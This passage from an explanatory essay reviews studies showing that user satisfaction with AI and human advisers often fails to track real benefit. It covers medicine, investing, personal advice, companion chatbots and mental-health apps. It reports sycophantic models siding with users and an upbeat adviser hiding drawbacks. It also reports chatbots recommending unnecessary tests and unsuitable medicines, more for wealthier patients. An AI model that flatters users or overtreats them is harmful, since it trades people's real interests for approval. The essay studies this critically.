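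Another trial aims to fix the failures that Bean and colleagues found. In *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, Lahore University of Management Sciences is recruiting people to compare a standard LLM interface with a structured one meant to address incomplete descriptions of symptoms and poor interpretation of the AI's advice. If it works, users could benefit more from a model without any improvement in its medical knowledge.

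### Choosing shares with an AI adviser

Investment choices are harder to score because nobody knows in advance which shares will do best, but experts can judge whether a share suits a particular investor. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) described three imaginary investors, each with three preferences. One investor wanted stable returns, well-established companies and regular dividends.

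Each participant played one of these investors. An AI adviser asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four companies, one at a time. The participant then ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored each company from 0 to 3 by how many of the investor's preferences it met, which gave a correct ranking for that investor.

The researchers compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. For four companies with no ties, it is

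ρ = 1 − Σd² / 10

where d is the difference between a company's positions in the two orders. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and random orders average 0. Suppose the expert's order is A, B, C, D. A participant who swaps A and B gets 0.8, and one who swaps A and C gets 0.2.

Every participant tried two versions of the adviser. In one comparison, both versions asked about preferences, but only the personalised version used the answers when it discussed the companies. In the other comparison, both versions were personalised but had different personalities.

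| Adviser | All participants | Preferences mostly understood | Preferences mostly misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 0.11 | – | – |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Personalised, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalised, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

*Average rank correlation with the expert's order. The first two rows come from 29 people and the last two from another 31.*

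Participants' choices scored 0.31 with the personalised adviser and 0.11 without personalisation, but Takayanagi and colleagues do not report this overall difference as significant. The improvement was significant only for people whose preferences the adviser had mostly identified correctly, who scored 0.48. When the adviser got those preferences wrong, participants' rankings tended to correlate negatively with the expert's.

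Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a misinformed adviser steers people towards the wrong shares. That is plausible, but the averages imply that the group with a score of −0.23 had only about seven people, and they were not randomly assigned to it. Some participants confused growth shares with value shares, which could have misled the adviser and also caused them to rank the companies badly regardless of its advice. The adviser also made its own mistakes, such as recording preferences that nobody had expressed.

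These misunderstandings resemble the ones in the medical experiment. A human financial expert who interviewed participants identified 85% of the preferences, compared with 70% for the AI advisers. The gap was widest for an investor who wanted risky, undervalued companies in industries that rise and fall with the economy, where the human identified 89% and the AI advisers averaged 53%. A client who doesn't know the terms may not notice when an adviser gets them wrong.

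Average satisfaction was 5.69 out of 7 with the personalised adviser and 5.35 with the other, which was not a significant difference. Participants also gave the two almost the same score for understanding their needs (5.72 and 5.76), although only the personalised one had used those needs in its advice. The only significant difference among seven questions was that participants thought the personalised adviser provided more of the financial knowledge they needed.

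Takayanagi and colleagues take this as evidence that people can't consistently tell good advisers from bad ones, but the satisfaction scores alone don't establish that. Satisfaction and the quality of people's choices were both higher with the personalised adviser, though with 29 people, either overall difference could be due to chance. A larger study might find that satisfaction does identify the better adviser. The scores for understanding needs are more worrying, because they concern exactly what the researchers changed and were slightly worse for the personalised adviser.

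### A cheerful adviser and a cautious one

The two personalities allow a more direct comparison of what people like with what helps them. Takayanagi and colleagues instructed an extroverted adviser to be outgoing, agreeable and open, and a conscientious one to be reserved, careful and anxious. Several participants described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident. The extroverted adviser used more positive words, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. The researchers read the conversations and found that the extroverted adviser focused on an investment's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks.

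People ranked the companies less well with the extroverted adviser (0.12 against 0.26) but were more willing to use it to help them choose shares (5.46 out of 7 against 4.89). Of the survey's seven questions, the one about willingness comes closest to measuring return visits. The difference in willingness was significant (p = 0.005) and would remain so after a simple correction for the number of questions.

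The other differences are less certain. According to the paper's abstract, participants were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser, but the scores were 5.58 and 5.27, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The paper also doesn't report a significant difference in how well people ranked the companies. The evidence is fairly good that participants would rather use the extroverted adviser, but much weaker that it led them to worse choices. The conversations do suggest how it could have done so. A warning about a company's debts is useful but unwelcome, as in the case of the rating model above where correct answers are less pleasant.

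All the advisers ran on Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in its family. A larger model would probably misunderstand fewer clients, though people might still prefer to hear good news. The participants also chose for imaginary investors, with none of their own money at stake.

### Influence that leaves ratings unchanged

The extroverted adviser differed from the conscientious one in both its manner and its account of the companies. Rahman and colleagues varied manner and content separately in the share-ranking experiment described earlier, in which GPT-5.4 argued for a ranking chosen in advance. They changed whether the AI matched its tone to the participant's personality and whether it tied its arguments to details such as the participant's job, income and values. They kept the recommended ranking, the evidence and the order of the arguments the same.

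Matching the participant's tone had no reliable effect on what people chose or what they thought of the AI. Their average willingness to return was 5.33 out of 7 without matching and 5.34 with it. This suggests that the extroverted adviser may have appealed to people partly because it described the companies more favorably. The comparison is loose, however, because matching each person's style is different from being cheerful with everyone.

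Tying the arguments to participants' lives changed their rankings but not their ratings of the AI. They did notice some influence, though. When the AI used personal details, their average score for how much it had influenced them rose from 4.46 to 5.20 out of 7.

People whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's moved the most towards it, although they rated its advice as less correct than others did. They moved more partly because they had more room to, but a low rating still did not mean that a person had ignored the advice.

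Less experienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones (5.14 against 4.29), and the conversation raised their confidence in their rankings about twice as much. They also moved further towards the AI's ranking, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The effect of personal details may have been fairly shallow, since they changed how people ranked the shares but not how likely people said they were to invest in them. Even so, an A/B test based on ratings would probably have found the two versions equally good, although one changed many more people's minds. If a company earned a commission on one of the shares, its satisfaction scores might not show that the AI was pushing customers towards that share.

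### Trust and the money people hand over

A company that runs a robo-adviser, a program that invests customers' money, can also measure how much they entrust to it. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether evidence of an adviser's quality changes that amount. They asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to say how much of it they would let an adviser at an online bank invest.

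One group read about a robo-adviser with no quality assurance. A second group read that TÜV, a well-known German inspection agency, had certified the program's processes. A third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed the program would follow customers' preferences and risk tolerance. The last group read about a human adviser with a professional certificate.

Trust predicted behaviour moderately well, explaining 24% of the variation in how much people invested. But neither the certificate nor the proof significantly changed trust or investment. Average trust was 3.16 out of 5 with no assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 with each of the other two programs. Tausch and colleagues see this as a hint of an effect on behaviour, but the amounts varied so much from person to person that chance could easily have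 produced the difference.

Participants may have had some reason to ignore the assurances. According to the descriptions, certification did not ensure that the program worked correctly, and the proof did not ensure proper standards and processes. Neither assurance guaranteed a profit. The money was also imaginary, so participants had little reason to study the details.

Participants reacted much more strongly to results. At the end, Tausch and colleagues told a random half of them that their investment had gained 10% a year for five years and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher in the group told of a gain. That group rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.42 in the group told of a loss.

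The researchers had attributed good and bad results to both the market and the adviser's strategy, so participants could reasonably change their opinions somewhat. But participants were randomly assigned to hear good or bad news about the same advisers. When share prices are rising, a real robo-adviser's customers may trust it more and leave more money with it, even if another adviser would have served them better.

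## Trials of personal advice and emotional support, with follow-up

The experiments above used imaginary patients and investors, so experts could judge which choices were better. When a woman is deciding whether to leave her job or forgive her sister, the best evidence of whether advice helped is how her life goes afterwards. Researchers therefore have to let people discuss their own problems and ask them later how they are doing. Several recent trials have done at least part of this.

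### Twenty minutes of advice

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a large trial of this kind, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,302 British adults and had each of them talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about a hobby or interest. The eight groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the model was told to emphasise safety, whether it was told to give specific, practical advice, and whether it could see the participant's personal details and survey answers.

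The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as mood, sleep, anxiety and feelings about work, into a single well-being score. Participants filled them in before the conversation, right after it, and again two to three weeks later. About 95% of participants returned for the last round.

By the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said they had followed its suggestions about hobbies. People were about as willing to act on important advice as on trivial advice, and more than 60% followed even the highest-stakes suggestions.

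The advice did not leave participants feeling better than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, well-being was 0.09 points lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). Two to three weeks later, it was 0.02 points lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Scores of this type usually have a standard deviation near 1, so both differences are small. Luettgau and colleagues think that talking about hobbies briefly raised well-being. They found no sign of lasting harm from the advice, since depression and anxiety worsened about equally often in every group.

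People whose model had personal details were slightly more likely to follow its advice than people whose model had none (77.7% against 73.6%), and their well-being at follow-up was 0.05 points higher. But their well-being was still no higher than the hobby group's.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, by 0.11 points at follow-up, and were more likely to say that it had made them feel better. In the hobby group, people who followed the chatbot's suggestions also improved more than those who didn't, by 0.17 points. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better, whatever the suggestions are. A company with data only on its advice users would not see the hobby group's results and might conclude that the advice worked.

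A general well-being score may not be sensitive enough to detect the effect of one good decision. If the advice led one person in twenty to a decision that raised their well-being by half a point, the average would rise by only 0.025 points, well within the margin of error. Two or three weeks is also too soon for most people to have changed careers, and someone who leaves a bad relationship may feel worse before they feel better. Luettgau and colleagues partly addressed this by asking people directly whether the advice they followed had made them feel better. The answers did not differ between the advice and hobby groups, though good advice about a marriage may lift people's mood less than good advice about a hobby.

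Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot's advice was better than a friend's or than no advice. The researchers also used a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one such reply.

### Five days with an adviser that knows the user

Repeated use raises ratings even when the product stays the same. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI remembered nothing between days, a second group's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's had a profile based on a long survey the participant had filled in beforehand.

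In all three groups, people rated the AI as more useful and more competent as the days passed, and felt closer to it. Personalisation made no significant difference to any of these trends. Because ratings rose even when the AI started afresh each day, a company that sees a similar rise could be wrong to credit its latest update.

After the first session, participants with a personalised AI were less inclined to take its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, which is the opposite of the effect Luettgau and colleagues found. The AI with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, so the instructions for personalising its replies may have caused the reluctance. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, fastest among people whose AI had the survey profile.

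On the last day, the researchers tested for over-reliance by having the AI suggest alternative uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People with a personalised AI did not accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions. Those whose AI had a memory accepted more of the plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory and could be due to chance.

By the end of the study, participants also reported being more comfortable seeking advice from a chatbot than from a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with human advisers fell in two of the groups. Among people whose AI had the survey profile, however, comfort with friends and experts held steady. Every group used an AI, so it is hard to tell whether the AI caused the fall. The final survey came straight after the fifth session, too early to show whether anyone's relationships had improved.

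### Advice that takes the user's side

An AI can easily please someone who asks about a quarrel by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models with people's answers to similar requests, and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, they chatted with an AI about a real conflict from their own past. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising.

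| | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +43% | −21% |
| Participant's own conflict | +25% | −10% |

*Change in average ratings with the sycophantic AI, compared with the other AI.*

In a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), participants discussed their own conflict with an AI. Those whose AI took their side rated its answers 9% higher than those who talked to the other AI, said they were 13% more likely to use it again, and trusted it more. Both groups mentioned objectivity or fairness about as often when they described the AI in their own words, so many people in the first group seem to have mistaken flattery for an impartial opinion.

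In the live chats, however, the other AI had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared a flattering AI with a critical one rather than a neutral one, and people may have rated the flattering AI higher partly because they disliked being condemned. The critical AI may also have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been if left alone. Nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the chat and did not check whether anyone apologised.

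A later three-week study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), used a fairer comparison. It randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, mostly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The neutral AI offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

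Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic AI consistently felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. They also became more inclined to take their problems to the AI, relative to friends and family. These results would have given a company good reason to choose the sycophantic AI.

But over the three weeks, the sycophantic AI did not improve people's emotional well-being compared with either of the other AIs. People who used it did not feel more understood by others than the neutral group did. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people. This difference is small and exploratory, so the evidence that the sycophantic AI did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did not improve well-being.

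Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether a single conversation with the sycophantic AI changed how 1,099 people saw a conflict. It did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but the result suggests that the critical AI may have accounted for part of the earlier effect.

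In a final experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three AIs without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People's preferences are a good guide to what helps them when they mainly want to feel understood for an evening, but a poor guide to which AI will help them decide whether to end a friendship.

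### Time spent with a chatbot and loneliness

Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier, but that could be because lonely people use chatbots more. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied this in a four-week trial with 981 adults (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked everyone to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

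The researchers decided which participants got a chatbot with a voice, but let everyone choose how long to talk to it. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. Talking to the chatbot may have caused this, but someone who broke up with a partner in the second week might also have become lonelier and so talked to the chatbot more.

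People randomly assigned the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those assigned text. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with a voice were slightly less lonely than those with text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale, and less dependent on the chatbot. The design that increased engagement therefore did not have the effect suggested by the data on heavy users.

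This does not show that voice was better overall, because the analysis compared people with equal use and so left out any effect of the extra time that the voices led people to spend. If that time made people lonelier, it could have cancelled out the benefit. The advantages of voice also shrank or disappeared among heavy users, particularly with the neutral voice.

Among people who used the chatbot equally, those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on it than those who chose their own. People assigned personal topics also talked to it for less time, 5.12 minutes a day compared with 6.02. A company that judged the two approaches by time spent would let people choose their topics, without learning about the effects on loneliness or dependence.

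Loneliness fell slightly across the whole study. But every participant used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one, and the fall could have come from something else, such as the time of year.

### Apps designed to support mental health

An app built specifically to improve well-being had more favourable results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot talks to users about their feelings and suggests activities such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to either the app or a waiting list, and followed them for six weeks.

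By the end, students with the app reported more positive emotions than those on the waiting list, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Their loneliness fell faster, and their resilience and sense of belonging grew more. Their mindfulness and scores on a broad measure of psychological well-being held steady, while both declined among students on the waiting list. The app made no significant difference to negative emotions, depression, anxiety or stress. Most of the students were not ill at the start, which left less room for improvement on the clinical measures.

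The students' opinions were consistent with these results. When the researchers asked what using the app had been like, 58% of those who answered said without prompting that their overall well-being had improved.

These results call for caution. The students on the waiting list knew they had not received the app, and those who had it may have expected to feel better. The paper tests eight main measures of well-being, and none of the differences in trend would remain statistically significant after a simple correction for testing that many. Two of the six researchers work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares.

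Flourish did better against no app than GPT-4o's advice did against a chat about hobbies, but the results don't conflict, because a chat about hobbies might also have done better than no app. Flourish may also have helped in ways that a single conversation could not, since users returned for weeks and the app encouraged them to do things with other people.

Flourish is designed to prevent problems in people who are mostly well. Other chatbots, such as Therabot, are designed to treat mental illness. Heinz and colleagues published a randomised trial of Therabot in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Trials like these can show whether an app works on average, but a company also needs to know whether people who use the app more get better faster if it wants to use engagement as a measure of benefit.

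Data from Mental, an app its developer markets mainly to men, show that engagement and satisfaction can look good without establishing whether users benefit. McAlister, Jewell and Huberty analysed 59,602 sessions by 5,082 paying users in *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support*. The average rating was 4.5 stars out of 5, and users followed 92.6% of sessions with another one. Heavy users dominate that second figure, because someone with 100 sessions contributes 99 returns. Of all users, 30.6% never came back after their first session.

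Each extra star was associated with 35% higher odds that the user would return. The study did not measure symptoms, so users may have returned for conversations that they enjoyed but that did nothing for their depression.

*Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health* (McAlister, 2026), a smaller study of the same app, compares 112 Mental users by session length and by how evenly they spread their sessions over time. McAlister notes that earlier research on digital mental health tools found only weak and inconsistent links between how much people used them and how much they improved.

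People whose sessions were long and clustered together had the mildest symptoms, averaging 2.7 out of 21 for anxiety and 3.5 out of 24 for depression. Those whose sessions were short and evenly spaced had the worst, averaging 10.0 and 10.6. Short, regular visits produce long streaks, so a company that judged its app by streaks might conclude that it was helping its most distressed users the most.

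That doesn't mean regular use made anyone worse. People who feel bad every day have more reason to open the app every day, and people who recover may stop until they next need it. The study measured symptoms only once, so it can't show who had improved since they started using the app.

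## Records and audits from clinics, financial advisers and trading apps

Clinics and brokers often have records of what happened to people long after they gave a rating or made a trade. The records cover real illnesses and real money, sometimes for tens of thousands of people over several years. But patients and investors mostly chose their own doctors and apps, so the satisfied ones may have differed from the rest to begin with. Some researchers avoid this problem by sending trained visitors with a fixed story to doctors, advisers or chatbots. These audits measure how good the advice is for a known problem, but the visitors never take the medicine or invest the money.

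### Satisfied patients and death rates

Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had recently seen a doctor. Patients reported how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and they rated all their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the five answers and compared the most and least satisfied quarters, adjusting for differences such as age, income, insurance, smoking, illness and earlier use of health care.

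The following year, the most satisfied patients were slightly less likely than the least satisfied to visit an emergency department, but their odds of a hospital stay were 12% higher. Their total care cost 8.8% more and their prescription drugs 9.1% more. Among 36,428 people followed for an average of 3.9 years, the most satisfied patients died at a 26% higher rate than the least satisfied (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). If 35 in every 1,000 of the least satisfied patients died, about 44 in every 1,000 otherwise similar patients in the most satisfied group would have.

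Fenton and colleagues suggest that satisfied patients may receive more care they don't need, such as scans they asked for, and that some of it harms them. The survey did not record whether treatments were necessary, so the study could not test this explanation.

*Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012), a letter to the same journal, gave several reasons why the study's methods might have produced a spurious result. A common objection is that seriously ill people depend more on their doctors, get more of their time and feel more grateful. They would then give higher ratings and be more likely to die, even if their care was excellent.

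Fenton and colleagues tried to rule this out. When they excluded patients with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, the difference in death rates grew to 44%. The most satisfied patients also tended to be healthier, with 27.9% rating their health as excellent, compared with 15.7% of the least satisfied. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, which used later data from the same survey, also found that healthier people were more satisfied.

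These checks are not conclusive. After adjustment, the most satisfied patients were more likely to rate their health as excellent or poor, so some very ill people may have been unusually satisfied. The list of eight chronic diseases also left out cancer. The researchers adjusted for earlier spending and self-rated health, which would capture some, but probably not all, of the difference between a cancer patient and a healthy person.

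Xu and colleagues (2014) later analyzed the same data, separating deaths that medical care could have prevented from those it could not. In slides about this work, co-author Ron Hays reports that death rates from causes care could not have prevented were at least 20% higher among the most satisfied patients than among the least satisfied. Differences in the quality of care are unlikely to explain those deaths, so part of the original result probably reflects differences between the patients. The study by Fenton and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that pleasing patients increases their risk of death, but it still gives good reason not to treat satisfaction as proof of good care.

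### Five stars for an antibiotic

Colds are a clearer test because researchers know which treatment is wrong. Viruses cause most acute respiratory infections, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. An unnecessary course can cause side effects and promotes antibiotic resistance, which may harm other people later.

Martinez and colleagues (2018) studied 8,437 virtual visits for respiratory infections with 85 doctors on an American telemedicine service, according to HealthExec's *RTI patients prescribed antibiotics during virtual visits more satisfied than others*. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 66.1% of visits, although these infections rarely need them. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) covers 47,695 rated visits at a different service, all for colds, similar upper respiratory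 infections or bronchitis. It excludes patients with other conditions that might justify an antibiotic.

| What the patient received | Five-star ratings, 2013–2016 | Five-star ratings, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| No prescription | 72.5% | 92.4% |
| Another medicine | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| An antibiotic | 90.9% | 97.7% |

*The first column of figures is from Martinez and colleagues, the second from Kambam and colleagues.*

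In both studies, patients who received an antibiotic were the most likely to give five stars. But most of the gap between an antibiotic and no prescription disappeared when patients got some other medicine (13.5 of the 18.4 percentage points in the earlier study). Many patients may want something to take, or a sign that the doctor believes they are ill. Consistent with this, patients in the later study gave higher ratings when the doctor called their illness bronchitis, even after adjustment for what they were prescribed.

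The differences in the later study could matter to a doctor whose employer tracks ratings, although they look small and Kambam and colleagues question whether they are meaningful. Patients who left without a prescription gave one star in 2.4% of visits, compared with 0.1% for those who got an antibiotic. When nearly everyone gives five stars, a few one-star ratings can make a large difference to a doctor's ranking.

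Doctors at the second service had been trained to avoid unnecessary antibiotics and to explain their decisions. They prescribed antibiotics less often than doctors at the first service, in only 14.8% of visits, yet 95.1% of their visits earned five stars, compared with about 87% at the first. Within each service, visits with an antibiotic prescription still got higher ratings. The comparison suggests that a company can avoid much of the conflict between good prescribing and good ratings, but it doesn't show that the training raised ratings, because the services differed in other ways, including when the visits took place.

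Other studies also suggest that doctors can satisfy patients without unnecessary antibiotics. In telemedicine visits for children, paediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors but had 50% higher odds of a five-star rating, according to CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019). When children got no antibiotic, each extra six seconds of the visit was associated with 3% higher odds of five stars, or about 16% for an extra half-minute. Longer visits may give doctors time to explain the decision, but parents who already like a doctor may also talk for longer.

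In *Implementation of an Antibiotic Stewardship Initiative in a Large Urgent Care Network*, average ratings for respiratory visits fell only from 4.4 to 4.3 during a programme to improve antibiotic prescribing. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome*, a study of people with acute coughs in several countries, found no general difference in satisfaction between those who got antibiotics and those who didn't. However, patients who had hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied if they left without them. Clinicians in that study were barely better than chance at telling which patients were satisfied, so a doctor who prescribes to avoid a complaint will often misjudge who would have complained.

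### What patients can judge

Most research on patients' opinions has found more favourable results than the study by Fenton and colleagues. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (Doyle and colleagues, 2013) covered 55 studies and found that better patient experience was consistently associated with safer and more effective care. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014) reached a similar conclusion. It also linked better experiences to less use of health care, whereas Fenton and colleagues had found more hospital stays and higher spending.

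Part of the disagreement comes from what patients can observe. A patient knows whether the doctor listened but usually not whether the doctor chose the right drug. Four of the five questions in Fenton and colleagues' study were about communication. Doyle and colleagues' review fits this explanation fairly well. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, it found positive links with health outcomes, taking medication as directed and using preventive care such as screening, but only "some evidence" of a link with the technical quality of care.

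Good communication can improve health even if patients can't judge anything else about their care. Someone who understands why she needs a blood pressure pill is more likely to take it. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, another review, cites research in which patients who were more satisfied with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to return to hospital within 30 days. A patient can tell whether anyone explained what to do at home, and that explanation may keep her from having to return.

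Treating colds differs from hospital care because the correct treatment, which excludes antibiotics, disappoints some patients. In the earlier rating model, this means correctness and pleasantness are negatively related for colds, while they may be positively related in a hospital. A well-run ward may be good at both answering questions and preventing infections, so patients who rate only how well nurses answer questions would still tend to pick the better ward.

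The reviews and the study of death rates also make different comparisons, as some of the favourable evidence compares hospitals instead of individual patients. For example, *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* reports that Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, paid $2,698 less for major surgery and the next 30 days at hospitals with higher satisfaction ratings. A hospital can earn good ratings by being well organised, even if its most satisfied patients are the ones who got the scans they asked for.

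Timing could explain more of the difference. Patients asked for ratings after treatment may rate their care more highly because they recovered well. Their ratings would then add little information about the care beyond what the outcomes already provide. Fenton and colleagues avoided this by measuring satisfaction before the spending and deaths they analysed, and the telemedicine services asked for ratings before anyone knew how the infection would turn out. Chatbot users also usually give ratings before the outcome is known.

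### A chatbot that orders too much

An audit found that a chatbot, like doctors who fear bad ratings, can overtreat patients. In *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases*, Si, Meng and colleagues tested ERNIE Bot, made by the Chinese technology company Baidu. They trained two healthy people to play patients with either asthma or unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain caused by reduced blood flow to the heart. The actors opened with a complaint such as shortness of breath and gave scripted answers to the chatbot's questions. They varied details such as age, sex and household wealth across 384 conversations.

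The researchers later ran 40 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and 40 with DeepSeek R1, using the same cases. For comparison, they arranged 40 visits to primary care doctors in Luohe, a medium-sized Chinese city. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which diseases the study would test.

| | ERNIE Bot | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 77.3% | 92.5% | 100% | 25.0% |
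| At least one correct medicine | 94.3% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |
| At least one unnecessary test | 91.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 35.0% |
| At least one unsuitable medicine | 57.8% | 67.5% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Average number of medicines | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 0.7 |

The chatbots diagnosed these two diseases much better than the doctors, but also recommended far more treatment. The scoring exaggerates both differences. A consultation counted as correct if any diagnosis was right and as unsafe if any medicine was unsuitable, so longer lists raised both rates. When Si and colleagues counted only the first diagnosis, ERNIE Bot's accuracy fell to 55.5%, still more than twice the doctors' rate. They also found that unnecessary items made up a similar share of the chatbots' and the doctors' recommendations. Even so, a patient who followed ERNIE Bot's advice would have taken about six times as many medicines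 as one who followed the doctors' advice.

ERNIE Bot made these recommendations after covering only 20.3% of the questions and tests that doctors considered essential, and only 5.1% for asthma. Patients can't easily notice the omission unless they know what a doctor should ask.

The chatbot also recommended more medicines to patients who said they were wealthier, an average of 4.45 compared with 3.73 for poorer patients with the same symptoms. It did not diagnose the wealthier patients significantly more accurately. A wealthy patient might have thought the longer list showed better care.

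Si and colleagues did not measure satisfaction, and their healthy actors had no symptoms to relieve. But a real patient could be content with overtreatment. A confident diagnosis and a long list of tests and medicines would look thorough to her. If one of four medicines eased her asthma, she couldn't tell that the other three did nothing. An unnecessary test could reassure her if it came back normal, or make her grateful for the chatbot's caution if it didn't. If an unsuitable medicine made her dizzy, she might blame the illness. Medical treatment is a credence good, so she might never learn that hers was excessive.

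Extra tests and prescriptions can also make patients less satisfied. A patient who pays for three tests may wonder whether she needed them all, and some people dislike taking pills. The telemedicine studies suggest that many patients still prefer to receive something, but their visits were short and the illnesses mild. A chatbot also only recommends tests, so a doctor or the patient's budget might prevent unnecessary ones.

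Si and colleagues suggest that the chatbots recommended so much because they learned from material that rewards exhaustive investigation and bear no responsibility for the consequences. *Quality and Accountability of ChatGPT in Health Care*, an earlier study of a wider range of diseases, similarly found that GPT-3.5, a model that powered ChatGPT, recommended unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 trials. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, but among the models that Si and colleagues compared, the ones that diagnosed better did not make more restrained recommendations.

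### Financial advisers who tell clients what pays

Human financial advisers can have a direct reason to recommend too much. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained visitors to advisers with different portfolios. Some presented a strategy of chasing recent high returns, which is usually bad for clients but gives an adviser more to sell. Others presented portfolios with a lot of their employer's shares, which is risky because a client could lose their job and savings together. A third group presented well-diversified, low-fee index funds, which already served the client well but left the adviser little to earn.

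A good adviser would have discouraged the first two strategies and left the third alone. Instead, the advisers encouraged visitors to chase returns and promoted actively managed funds with higher fees, even to those who already had the cheap, diversified portfolio. Mullainathan and colleagues conclude that advisers often fail to correct clients' mistakes and reinforce those that earn the advisers money.

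ThinkAdvisor's *Most Advisors Caught Failing Clients in Research Sting* (2012) explains that the audit took place around Boston and covered ordinary retail advisers with less wealthy clients. The audit doesn't show how private wealth managers behave, and the market may have changed since. It also didn't measure whether real clients were happy with the advice. But it assessed the quality of the advice more directly than a client survey could, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each portfolio before the meeting.

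A client might never notice the harm done by high fees. If she has $100,000 in funds that earn 6% a year before fees, after 20 years she would have about $315,000 with annual fees of 0.1%, but only about $260,000 with fees of 1.1%. If an adviser moved her into the more expensive funds, her statements would show her savings more than doubling but not the $55,000 she lost, and she might recommend him to her friends.

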